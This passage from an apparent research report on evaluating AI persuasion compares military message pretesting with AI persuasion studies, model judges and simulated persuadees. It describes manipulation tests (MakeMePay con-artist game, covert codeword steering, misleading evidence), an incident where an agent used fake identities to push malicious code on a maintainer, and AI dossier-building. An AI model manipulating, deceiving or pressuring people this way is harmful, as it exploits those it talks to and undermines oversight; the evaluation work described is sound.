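The messages may still have had an effect. A seller of targeting makes at least two claims, that the profiles are accurate and that messages matched to them persuade better than ordinary ones. The Oklahoma test checked the accuracy of the company's predictions. Testing the claim about persuasion would have required sending matched and unmatched messages to similar voters at random, and the company never published such a comparison. A client's election win doesn't show that matched messages persuade better, because candidates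 win for many reasons.

### Who takes part in AI studies

The largest AI persuasion study, published in *Science* in 2025, had nearly 77,000 participants, all in the UK, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, says it covered more than 700 political issues. The Google DeepMind study covered three countries, and its results differed between them.

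Participants are usually adults who volunteer for paid online research. They don't include children, people who never take surveys, or people who don't speak a language the researchers use. Researchers also mostly exclude people in acute distress, for good ethical reasons. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to determine. Paid volunteers probably read more attentively than most people, which gives an argument more chance to work, but some have taken part in many studies and may be on their guard. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the outside world, and the mismatch between participants and the public may be one reason.

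Researchers also lose people after recruiting them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, an experiment described below, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people a set of values to act on and excluded 182 of 413 games because the person's first choice didn't fit those values. The rule makes sense, since nobody can interpret a change of mind in someone who misunderstood the task. But the results then describe people who follow instructions carefully, who may respond to arguments differently from those excluded.

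### Personalisation

If audience analysis works as the Army hopes, a model should persuade better when it knows something about its listener. The evidence is split. *Sensed but Not Told (2026)* cites experiments in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values persuaded better than generic ones, and large studies in which tailoring added little to a good generic prompt. In the 2025 *Science* study, personalisation mattered less than how developers had trained and prompted the model. Pooling the studies doesn't help much yet, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found only one that explicitly used personalisation.

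Part of the disagreement may come from the word "tailoring." *Personalized to Persuade (2026)* lists three strategies that researchers have called by that name: telling people that a message is meant for them, giving them information about themselves, and choosing content that fits their beliefs or circumstances. It also cites an argument by the psychologists Teeny and Matz that tailoring to someone's age or sex shouldn't help if those traits don't matter to that person. Teeny and Matz recommend using personality or moral values instead. Their argument is similar to the Army's warning about demographic sets.

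Describing the audience wrongly can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale? (2026)* reports two studies in which people read donation appeals that were generic, personalised to them, or personalised to somebody with different traits. The wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worse than the generic ones, while the correctly personalised appeals did better than the generic ones only in the second study.

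Whether personalisation helps therefore depends on how often the profile is right. If a correct profile raises the average donation by £1 and a wrong one lowers it by £2, the profile has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for personalisation to raise donations overall. A company whose predictions were wrong for more than half of the voters it picked out, as in Oklahoma, would then have done better with a generic message.

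To measure how much a profile helps, an evaluator should compare the same model with the participant's own profile, with another participant's profile and with no profile. Comparing the model with human persuaders can't show whether the profile helped, because the model might have beaten them without it.

### Do models reason about the listener?

Moore and colleagues tested whether a model works out what its listeners know and want, and whether it needs to do so to persuade them. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts and starts out preferring a different proposal from the persuader's. It switches to the persuader's choice if it learns only two particular facts, but to the third proposal if it learns all four. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values, and reveal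 only the facts that help.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully and always chose the best proposal on the facts it had, so rhetoric couldn't sway it. When persuaders had to discover what the bot knew and valued, humans succeeded in 29% of games and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in 6%, which was no better than chance. When the researchers showed them this information, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and humans in 22%. The transcripts suggest that o3 did so badly without it because it asked fewer questions than humans did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), often including the ones that lost the game.

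The second experiment replaced the bot with people, who were assigned values by the researchers. o3 now succeeded in 51% of games even when it had to discover those values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. These two groups had only 43 and 44 games, so the gap could be chance, but o3 was clearly no longer failing as it had with the bot. Telling o3 what was in the listener's mind no longer made a detectable difference. In a third experiment, people acted on their own opinions, and o3 again did better than human persuaders, although the difference was significant only when the persuaders had information about the listener.

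The habit that made o3 fail with the bot may even help with people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and attributes the models' advantage mainly to how much information they could deploy quickly. Coached experts could match a model limited to human writing speed and length. These experiments used a different task, so the link to o3's behaviour is only plausible.

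A model can persuade people without understanding them, at least in short conversations, so a low score on a test of reasoning about other minds gives evaluators no reason to think it is unpersuasive. Moore and colleagues found a weakness in such reasoning in o3, which is now well behind the best models, so newer models may not have it. A model that could both supply a lot of information and work out what to leave unsaid might be more persuasive than either ability alone would suggest.

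### What an average can hide

Suppose a test finds that talking to a model raises people's agreement with a claim by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved by 3 points, or a tenth of people may have moved by 30 points and the rest not at all.

A small shift in everyone and a large shift in a few people can have similar effects on a yes-or-no decision such as a vote. If answers form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25, shifting everyone by 3 points moves about 5% of people across the midpoint, and shifting a tenth of them by 30 points moves about 4%. But some actions, such as putting one's savings into a scheme, require near-certainty. If people act only at 90 or above, the uniform shift moves about 1.5% of people past that threshold and the concentrated shift about 3%.

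A researcher needs about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point average shift. The researcher can't use the averages to distinguish an even shift from a concentrated one, because they are identical in both cases. The concentrated shift does raise the standard deviation in the treated group from 25 to about 26.6. Detecting that rise takes about 2,100 people per group, even if the answers are normally distributed and the susceptible people start out no different from the rest, and the researcher still wouldn't know which people were susceptible.

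If the researcher knew in advance who was susceptible, a hundred of those people would be enough to show the 30-point effect clearly. Usually the researcher knows only a trait that is loosely related to susceptibility. Say half the participants are lonely, and 15% of lonely people are susceptible, compared with 5% of the others. The average effect is then 4.5 points among lonely people and 1.5 points among the others. The 3-point difference is as large as the overall effect, but detecting it takes four times as many people, about 4,360 per group. This is because each average comes from half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. If 12.5% of lonely people and 7.5% of the others are susceptible, the difference falls to 1.5 points and the researcher needs about 17,440 people per group.

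Asking people for their view both before and after the conversation brings these numbers down and can reveal 30-point jumps in individual people. Some people change their answers a lot for no reason, so the researcher should count the jumps in the comparison group too. The researcher should also name the traits beforehand, because about one in twenty irrelevant traits will pass the usual significance test by luck. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's prior stance, their knowledge of the topic and how much they cared about it, so these traits are possible candidates.

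The Department of the Army tells analysts to look for what the whole audience has in common and not to base decisions on a narrow segment. That is good advice for a commander who needs many people to act, but a safety evaluator may need to focus on a narrow segment because most of the harm could occur there.

### A mass audience or one well-placed person

A segment can be as small as one person. The Department of the Army says that leaders are hard to influence but that persuading one can have a tremendous impact, and it gives the secretariat of North Korea's ruling party as an example. By the ceiling argument, such people matter so much because an official who alone can approve a payment accounts for all of the approvals, while a Blue militia accounts for at most a tenth of the violence.

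Gausen argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that a person who can be persuaded can be the weak point in defences against other AI risks, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of human control. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in July 2026 in which an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

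An average effect is a reasonable guide to a mass audience, because a campaign that reaches a million people gets roughly that average. It can be badly wrong about one person, especially if the persuader chooses that person. Suppose a tenth of people move by 30 points and the rest don't move. If 20 typical people can each open a door, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them is in the susceptible tenth. If two of them have to agree and the persuader can't choose which two, the chance that both are susceptible is about 1%. A 30-point change of opinion doesn't mean someone will open the door, and people with such jobs may be warier than most. But the danger depends on the approval rules as well as on the model.

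Choosing the right person used to take a lot of work. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers using public sources. The agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. In a separate test, volunteers read an AI-written dossier about themselves and estimated how long a person would need to compile it; the median estimate was 30 hours. Paleka and colleagues did not test whether the dossiers made anyone easier to persuade, and the mixed evidence on personalisation is a reason not to assume that they did. A dossier might still help a persuader decide whom to approach.

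A test of this threat needs participants who do the job in question, such as software maintainers or payment clerks, and who have agreed to join a realistic simulation. Researchers should report the share who take the harmful action, how many attempts the model had, and whether anyone had warned the participants. Such people are hard to recruit, so the samples will be small. If none of 20 maintainers accepts the malicious code, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, about 300 maintainers would all have to refuse.

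## Testing messages on panels, model judges and simulated people

Before soldiers release a message, they test it on a few people. Members of the target audience are the best people to ask, but they may be behind enemy lines, so the Army has long accepted substitutes. AI evaluators also use substitutes when they have another language model grade the tested model or play the person the tested model is trying to persuade.

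### How soldiers pretest a message

According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases New TM for Target Audience Analysis*, the Army had not yet published the companion volumes on preparing, executing and assessing when it released its 2024 manual on audience analysis. Two older manuals describe the pretest in detail. The Department of the Army's 1979 manual on psychological operations required a pretest for all propaganda. The U.S. Army's *Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2003) gives fuller instructions and covers more openly what can go wrong.

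The U.S. Army prefers to survey the audience directly. Soldiers draw a random sample, show people the leaflet and ask everyone the same questions. They avoid leading questions, put sensitive questions between neutral ones and reverse some of the rating scales so that people can't tick the same end of every scale. The Army warns that street-corner interviews are a poor substitute for a random sample, because a corner near a factory attracts different people from one near an exclusive department store.

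One of the Army's sampling examples leaves out a necessary step. In a population of 200 wealthy, 600 average and 200 poor people, the soldier interviews 50 from each group so that the smaller groups are properly represented. This works well for comparing the groups, but to get the overall figure the soldier also has to weight each group by its real size. If 90% of wealthy people like a poster and only 30% of everyone else does, half of the 150 people in the sample will like it, compared with 42% of the population. An AI evaluator who recruits equal numbers of supporters and opponents has to weight the results in the same way.

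Surveys require time and access to the audience, which the U.S. Army calls "luxuries the typical PSYOP unit seldom has". Soldiers who can't reach the audience may assemble a panel of five to a hundred stand-ins, such as prisoners of war, refugees and defectors. The Army admits that former members of the audience no longer live under the same conditions as current ones. Prisoners may also give the answers they think their captors want. In 1979, the Army therefore told soldiers to promise anonymity and explain that cooperating would neither affect a prisoner's status nor earn a reward. This may help, but prisoners still depend on the people questioning them. Group discussions are quicker than separate interviews, but people may go along with the majority to avoid criticism.

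The U.S. Army says its simplest and most frequently used way to test a message is to show it to a panel of experts, who should have lived in the audience's country recently. The panel predicts whether people there will understand the message, believe it and act on it. Nobody from the audience takes part, and the Army accepts that the predictions are valid only to the extent that the experts can identify with the audience.

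The Department of the Army also described a test in which a soldier shows panel members a new leaflet alongside leaflets that the Army has already used on real audiences and rated as very effective, moderately effective or not effective. If most of the panel think the new leaflet will do better than those with the lower ratings, the unit may use it. Doing better than a leaflet that failed is a low standard, and the Department does not explain how soldiers should arrive at the old ratings. But the comparison can also test the panel, because a soldier should not rely on members who prefer the leaflets that failed to the ones that worked. AI evaluators should test a model judge in the same way, by checking whether it correctly ranks messages whose effects on people researchers have already measured.

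### Why a rating is not an effect

A pretest is good at finding mistakes. Readers can explain what they think a leaflet means, say whether a colour or symbol offends them, and choose between two versions. A small panel is often enough. If a fifth of the audience would misunderstand a leaflet, a panel of ten randomly chosen readers has an 89% chance of including at least one person who would.

Readers are less reliable when asked whether the leaflet is persuasive, because they are judging the message rather than reporting a change in their own views. A reader who already agreed with the leaflet may rate it highly even though it didn't change their mind. Another may admire the argument and remain unconvinced.

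Researchers call such ratings perceived message effectiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* warns that they may overstate persuasion, because people give socially desirable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. The meta-analysis used measures closer to belief or behaviour where possible, but two of its 12 effect sizes rest on ratings, both from a study of pro-vaccination messages.

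Ratings and effects can even move in opposite directions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants did a role-playing exercise about how developers train language models. Everyone then talked to AI agents that tried to persuade them, for example to donate money or book a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had done the exercise, yet on average they rated the agents as more persuasive (5.21 against 4.85). The difference in ratings was clearest for the hotel agent (5.23 against 4.44). The exercise may have taught people to recognise a skilful attempt without giving in to it. The evidence isn't strong, since the overall difference in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance and the difference in persuasion only just reached it.

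*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares persuasiveness ratings with opinion shifts, message by message, among 73 people who changed their opinion after talking to a model. Questions about sources were the most likely to precede a shift, but people gave the highest ratings to replies that drew on their own stories. Logical appeals preceded a shift half of the time, but people rated only 34% of them as persuasive. One participant called a message persuasive but ended up holding the original view more firmly. Because the analysis covers only people who changed their minds, it can't show how often each kind of message fails.

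### Model judges

A model judge usually follows written criteria. It does the same job as the Army's expert panel and has the same weakness, which is that it only predicts how other people will react. It can also grade thousands of messages overnight at low cost.

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (Dementaviciute and others, 2026) reviewed 30 automated methods from 27 papers. Researchers had checked only some of these against people. Agreement was strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Dementaviciute and colleagues' later comparison of nine methods included one such check, in which GPT-4o chose the more convincing of two written justifications and agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time. But these people were also judging the texts, so even a judge that always agreed with them would be measuring perceived effectiveness.

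The same is true of scorers trained on human ratings. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, collected pairs of short texts, had people rate which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and trained a model to predict the ratings. This is a reasonable way to study language, but a developer who wants to know whether a text would change anyone's mind has to measure that separately.

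*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people who had changed their minds. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion for others to challenge and award a delta to any reply that changes their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that earned a delta and one to the same post that did not. Eight models, each playing the person who wrote the post, read the replies one at a time and judged whether each would change their view.

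Half of the replies had worked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80% of the replies would succeed, while GLM-4.7 judged that about 33% would. An evaluator who relied on Gemini would overestimate how often arguments work, and one who relied on GLM-4.7 would underestimate it.

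An evaluator can't fix this by averaging several judges, because the models agreed with each other much more than with people. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to change a human poster's mind but less likely to convince the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. But even an excellent judge would get some of these cases wrong, because a poster may never have read an unsuccessful reply, or another reply may have already changed their mind.

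*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a much better result on human debates, where the judge's scores separated debates in which a user had marked a change of view with a delta well from the others. This is probably because this judge could read how the user responded. The researchers couldn't calculate the same score for counselling replies because that dataset does not include patients' reactions. Recognising that someone has changed their mind is easier than predicting that they will, so evaluators can put more trust in a model that reads transcripts of real people than in one that predicts how people would respond to a text.

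### Simulated people

In 1979 the Department of the Army told soldiers to have each member of a panel of stand-ins imagine being in the audience's position. Telling a model to play a sceptical voter is a similar method, except that a defector on such a panel had once belonged to the audience and the model never has.

Researchers also use models as survey respondents by giving each one a demographic profile and asking for its opinions. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models can reproduce the opinions of demographic groups, and other evidence that they are very inaccurate for particular groups and topics. Even a perfect match would not show that a model responds to persuasion as people do, because it could reproduce older farmers' opinions of a policy and still fail to predict which argument would change their minds.

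A simulated persuadee's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted a test in which the tested model tries to get a persuadee to agree to a harmless request. The persuadee accepted almost every request unless it was told to resist, so the evaluator largely decides how difficult the test is. In another test, about eating less meat, the researchers used one persona who was easy to persuade and one who was hard. The tested models ranked differently with the two personas (a correlation of −0.30). Chen and colleagues found that all eight of their models became more resistant to persuasion when told to observe the person who wrote the post rather than play that person.

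Results also depend on which model plays the persuadee. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Rankings of persuaders may change less than their scores. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their persuadee with a model from another company, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 on one test and 0.83 on another. However, two models can agree with each other without either responding like a real person. Bozdag and colleagues report that their own results agree with human assessments from earlier studies.

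In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to report their belief after each message from a model. Among the 84 people analysed, about half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary simulated persuadees did not reproduce these patterns. The researchers then built a persuadee that keeps track of several linked beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message. Unlike the ordinary one, it did not move towards a naive persuader's position. How leading models ranked as persuaders also depended on which persuadee they faced.

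Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how human each conversation looked, from 0 to 100, to compare the simulations. Real people scored 80, the ordinary simulated persuadee 65 and the new one 81. This is encouraging, but it shows only that another language model rates the new persuadee as humanlike. A stronger check is to predict how particular people's beliefs will change and compare the predictions with what those people report. The researchers also began doing this with 76 people who had reported their related beliefs.

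Military writers are interested in AI models of audiences too. An article in Small Wars Journal calls for systems that have the historical memory and cultural context of a specific target audience and could identify why a message resonates with it. The article is a proposal and doesn't establish whether any armed force pretests messages on simulated people. A force that did would find its simulations harder to validate than an AI company would, because it would most want to simulate the audiences it cannot reach, and it has the fewest real reactions from those audiences to compare with the simulated ones.

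### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

Two of the best-known tests that use simulated persuadees are games designed by OpenAI. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran one of them, the con-artist game MakeMePay, for 250 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The persuadee started with an imaginary $100, and the score was the average donation. The same average could come from many small donations or a few large ones, so evaluators should also report how often the persuadee paid.

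In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a secret codeword and has 15 rounds to get the persuadee to say it. The model wins if the persuadee says the word before the model does and can't guess afterwards which word it was. This measures how well a model can covertly steer a conversation, which is a form of manipulation, but the model can win without changing the persuadee's views.

Both games count events in the conversation, so their scores depend less on a judge's opinion than ratings do. But a simulated persuadee loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money, and a person giving away real money may be much more careful.

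### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues published the most direct evidence on whether automated persuasion tests measure the same thing. They adapted nine published tests to a shared set-up, with GPT-4.1-mini as every persuadee and GPT-4o as every judge, and ran them on fifteen models. The models ranged from a small Llama model to five frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also tested each model on knowledge and reasoning, and separately on following instructions, then averaged the two results as a measure of general capability.

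| Test | What the tested model does | What determines the score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a claim about a social or political issue | Change in the persuadee's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justifies choosing one argument over another | A judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourages someone to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intentions | 0.63 |
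| Rewrite Text | Makes a human-written text more persuasive | A scorer trained on human ratings | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the persuadee to say a secret word | Whether the persuadee says it unawares | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist asking for money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
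| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the persuadee gives that answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer in a debate with two other models | How many of them adopt it | Not calculated |

Eight of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers compared one half of the items with the other. Mislead Debate was the exception, largely because the researchers had capped message length. Without the cap, it gave consistent results too, but ranked the models quite differently.

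The correlation used to compare the rankings is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.25 over the eight reliable tests, and the highest value for any pair was 0.73. At 0.25, two tests agree on which of two models is more persuasive in roughly 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first. Correcting for noise within the tests raises the average only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement. The choice of models leaves more uncertainty, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.50.

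The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but about zero among the five frontier models. The tests could therefore often identify a weak model, but they gave inconsistent rankings of the strong models, which regulators worry about most. Five models are very few to rank, and refusals count as failures in these figures, so some of the inconsistency may reflect which tasks each model refused.

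How persuasive a model is seems to depend on the type of task. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with each other at 0.56 on average, while the three reliable manipulation tests (MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim) did so at only 0.03. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this split as tentative, because they tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

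### Separating ability from willingness

Claude Fable 5.1 did badly on the manipulation tests largely because it refused to take part. It declined every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refusals and empty replies instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation between the eight tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Refusals therefore explain some of the disagreement between the tests, but not most of it. Excluding them also leaves a model that refuses everything without a score.

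Some refusals are easy to miss. In False Claim, the tested model is asked to write a paragraph supporting a false answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead. If only explicit refusals were counted, it would seem to have tried to mislead the persuadee and failed. The fifteen models declined the task in one of these two ways in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and those that declined more often scored lower.

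If a refusal or correction counts as zero, a model's score is the share of attempts in which it argues as asked, multiplied by its success rate in those attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol argued as asked about 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those attempts, so its score is 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. A hypothetical model with the study's highest rate of arguing as asked (88%) and its median success rate (63%) would score 0.88 × 0.63 = 0.55. It would look much more persuasive than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it succeeds less often when it argues as asked.

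GPT-5.6 Sol would catch up with the other model, without becoming any more persuasive, if it argued as asked 61% of the time. A change in safety training or a cleverly worded request could have that effect. For a malicious user who can get around the refusals entirely, the relevant figures are closer to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for the other model. But the 91% may be too high, because the paragraphs GPT-5.6 Sol was willing to write may have been about claims that are easier to defend. The evaluator could check this by comparing the models only on questions that both attempted.

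Five of the seven academic studies behind the nine tests do not mention refusals. Evaluators should publish how often the model argues as asked, how often it succeeds in those cases, and the combined score.

Refusals also explain why the more capable models scored lower on False Claim, since they declined the task more often. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, the more capable models scored higher, and False Claim's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

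Subjective Opinion, by contrast, ranks models so similarly to general capability that a developer may learn little from it beyond what a standard benchmark would show. Some correlation is expected, since a persuasive model presumably needs knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. But two persuasion tests can agree merely because capable models do well on both. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 after the researchers removed the part that general capability predicts. The same adjustment lowered the average correlation across all eight tests from 0.25 to 0.15. An evaluator who reports that a new model is more persuasive should therefore also report how much more capable it is in general.

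### Where automated tests are useful

Automated tests can help researchers decide what to test on people. An evaluator with two hundred combinations of model and instructions can't afford a human experiment on each, but can use a simulated persuadee to find the ones that refuse, go off topic or repeat themselves. The human experiment should include some low-scoring combinations as well as the best ones. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the simulation is screening out messages that would have worked on people.

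The tests can also be used for regression checks, in which a developer runs the same test on each new version of a model to see whether anything has changed. The persuadee doesn't need to be very realistic for this, but the developer should keep both it and the judge fixed, and run the old model again alongside the new one. Small differences aren't worth investigating, because they may be due to chance. MakeMeSay, as Dementaviciute and colleagues ran it, has only 50 games per model, so if the old model wins about half of them, the new one's win rate has to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A change in the refusal rate may be the most useful result, because the developer can observe it directly, without assuming anything about how people would react.

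Evaluators can use simulated people for tasks that would harm real ones, such as extracting money from a lonely person or talking someone out of medical treatment. A high score is a reason to look for a safer version of the task to try on volunteers. A low score is harder to interpret, especially for outsiders, who can test only the released model with all its safety training. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which gives them a better idea of what it could do if its refusals failed.

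## Running controlled experiments on people

The 2010 joint manual doesn't mention comparison groups in its instructions for evaluating a campaign. Yet the US Army ran large controlled experiments on persuasion during the Second World War, and the Air Force paid for more in the early 1950s. Researchers who test AI models on people now use much the same designs, with some improvements, and face several of the same problems.

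### The wartime film studies

In 1942 General George Marshall asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films to explain to recruits why they were fighting. Capra made seven 50-minute films, titled *Why We Fight*. Army psychologists tested four of them, and three members of the team, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, published the results in 1949. Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* gives the fullest figures for *The Battle of Britain*.

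That test involved 4,200 soldiers, half of whom saw the film. The psychologists paired whole companies whose men were similar in age, region of birth and Army test scores, and compared those that saw the film with those that didn't. Most of the men answered one questionnaire before the film and another a week after it. A further 1,200 answered only afterwards, so earlier questions couldn't have alerted them to what the psychologists were looking for.

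The men thought they were answering a "general opinion survey". It included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose, and the second version had "REVISED" printed across the top to explain why they were filling it in again. The answers were anonymous, and no officers were in the room.

| What the soldiers said | Had not seen the film | Had seen the film |
|---|---|---|
| Knew why German bombers failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% |
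| Credited British resistance for the failure to conquer Britain | 48% | 70% |
| Saw the bombing as an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% |
| Thought unconditional surrender was important | 60% | 62% |
| Wanted to join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% |

The film taught facts very well and changed some interpretations of them, but it had almost no effect on motivation, which it was mainly made to improve. General attitudes to the British hardly changed either. Lowery and De Fleur count a difference of six points as statistically significant, yet they call a seven-point rise in the share who thought the British were doing all they could "negligible". The film may therefore have improved attitudes a little.

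An evaluator who relied only on the fact quiz, or only on the men's opinions of the films, would have concluded that the films were very successful. Fewer than 10% of the men gave any of them a negative appraisal. Hovland and colleagues suggested that recruits had already got the general message from newspapers and newsreels, which left less for the films to change, while the detailed facts were new to almost everyone.

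Assigning whole companies makes the results less precise, because men in the same company share officers, news and gossip and so tend to give similar answers. The companies in part of this test had about 150 men each. If only 1% of the variation in answers lay between companies, the variance of the results would be about 2.5 times (1 + 149 × 0.01) as large as with individual assignment. The 4,200 soldiers would then provide about as much information as 1,700 individually assigned men. AI evaluators face the same problem if they assign whole classrooms or offices.

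The Army team also varied single features of a message. They recorded two radio talks arguing that the war in the Pacific would be long, one of which included some opposing arguments. According to a June 1949 essay from the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, the two-sided version worked better on men who initially disagreed and on men with higher test scores. It worked least well on less able men who already agreed. According to the essay, such experiments are more useful, even for practical purposes, than evaluations of a particular film, because the findings also apply to future messages.

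### Leaflets over American towns

From 1951 to 1953, the Air Force paid sociologists at the University of Washington more than $300,000 for Project Revere, a study of how messages spread from leaflets. According to Friedman's *Project Revere*, the project dropped roughly three-quarters of a million leaflets over about 30 communities.

In an early trial, researchers posing as coffee company representatives taught a six-word slogan to 17% of a town's households. They promised a free pound of coffee to every household that knew it when they came back, and 84% of those interviewed knew the slogan. The trial had no comparison town, so the result mainly shows how fast people spread a message when they are rewarded for knowing it.

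A later trial compared four towns of about 1,000 people each, where aircraft dropped different numbers of leaflets about sheltering refugees. By the end of the first day, 18% of people had learned the message in the town that received one leaflet per person, 32% in the two towns that received four, and 55% in the town that received sixteen.

The researchers expected these figures to follow an equation from the psychology of sensation, R = a ln S + b, where R is the share of people who learn the message, S is the number of leaflets per person, and a and b are constants. If the equation holds, each fourfold increase in leaflets adds the same number of percentage points. But the first fourfold increase added 14 points and the second added 23. The gain from each extra leaflet per person still fell, from 4.7 points to 1.9. With only one town at each end of the range, nobody can tell whether the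 equation was wrong or one of the towns was unusual.

The main experiment, in 1953, tested ratios from one leaflet for every four people to 32 leaflets per person in eight towns. Otto Larsen, who wrote the report, concluded that four to eight leaflets per person was the most efficient dose. More people saw the leaflet than knew its message, and more knew the message than acted on it. Larsen also warned that it was unknown how far results from these peaceful towns would generalise.

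Comparing messages proved harder than comparing quantities. In one trial, four matched towns each received a different appeal: earn a dollar, help civil defence, help science, or be a modern Paul Revere. The patriotic appeal brought the most replies and the dollar appeal had the highest rate of compliance, but with one town per appeal, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of the town. Another trial avoided this problem by dropping 28 versions of a blood donation leaflet on a single town. The 344 people who responded had seen almost four leaflets each on average, which made it difficult to attribute their responses to any one version. AI evaluators can avoid both problems by assigning messages to each person separately and controlling what that person reads.

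### The parts of a sound experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that are a good template for evaluators. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. A computer then randomly assigned them a persuader, and they rated their agreement again after the conversation.

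Random assignment makes the groups alike on average even in traits that nobody measured, which the Army's matching of companies could not do. But the groups can still come to differ after assignment. Participants assigned to a human sometimes had to wait for one to become free, and some never got a partner. If impatient people gave up, those who stayed would differ from the AI group. The researchers checked this and found that it did not alter the AI's advantage. They also had to account for people in the first three experiments holding about four conversations each. Four conversations with one person provide less information than conversations with four people, just as soldiers from one company provide less information than the same number from different companies.

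People's answers can shift between two questionnaires even if nobody tries to persuade them. The control group therefore also talked with ChatGPT-4o, but about a neutral topic. Evaluators should always say what the control group did, because this determines what the measured effect includes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) mostly showed their control group an unrelated video, so the effects they measured include any change in people's answers caused by chatting itself.

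The outcome in the first three experiments was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, which is less noisy than a single rating. The researchers report effects on this scale in percentage points, but a rise of ten points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. These effects are not directly comparable with those reported by Chen and colleagues, who recorded whether each participant supported the position afterwards. In their study, an effect of ten points means that ten more people in every hundred supported it.

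Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their planned measures and analyses before they collect data. This is stricter than the Joint Chiefs' practice of setting criteria early and adjusting them during the campaign. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they disclose the change. Chen and colleagues, for example, replaced their planned method of combining results with one that lets effects vary between issues, and reported that their findings held with either method.

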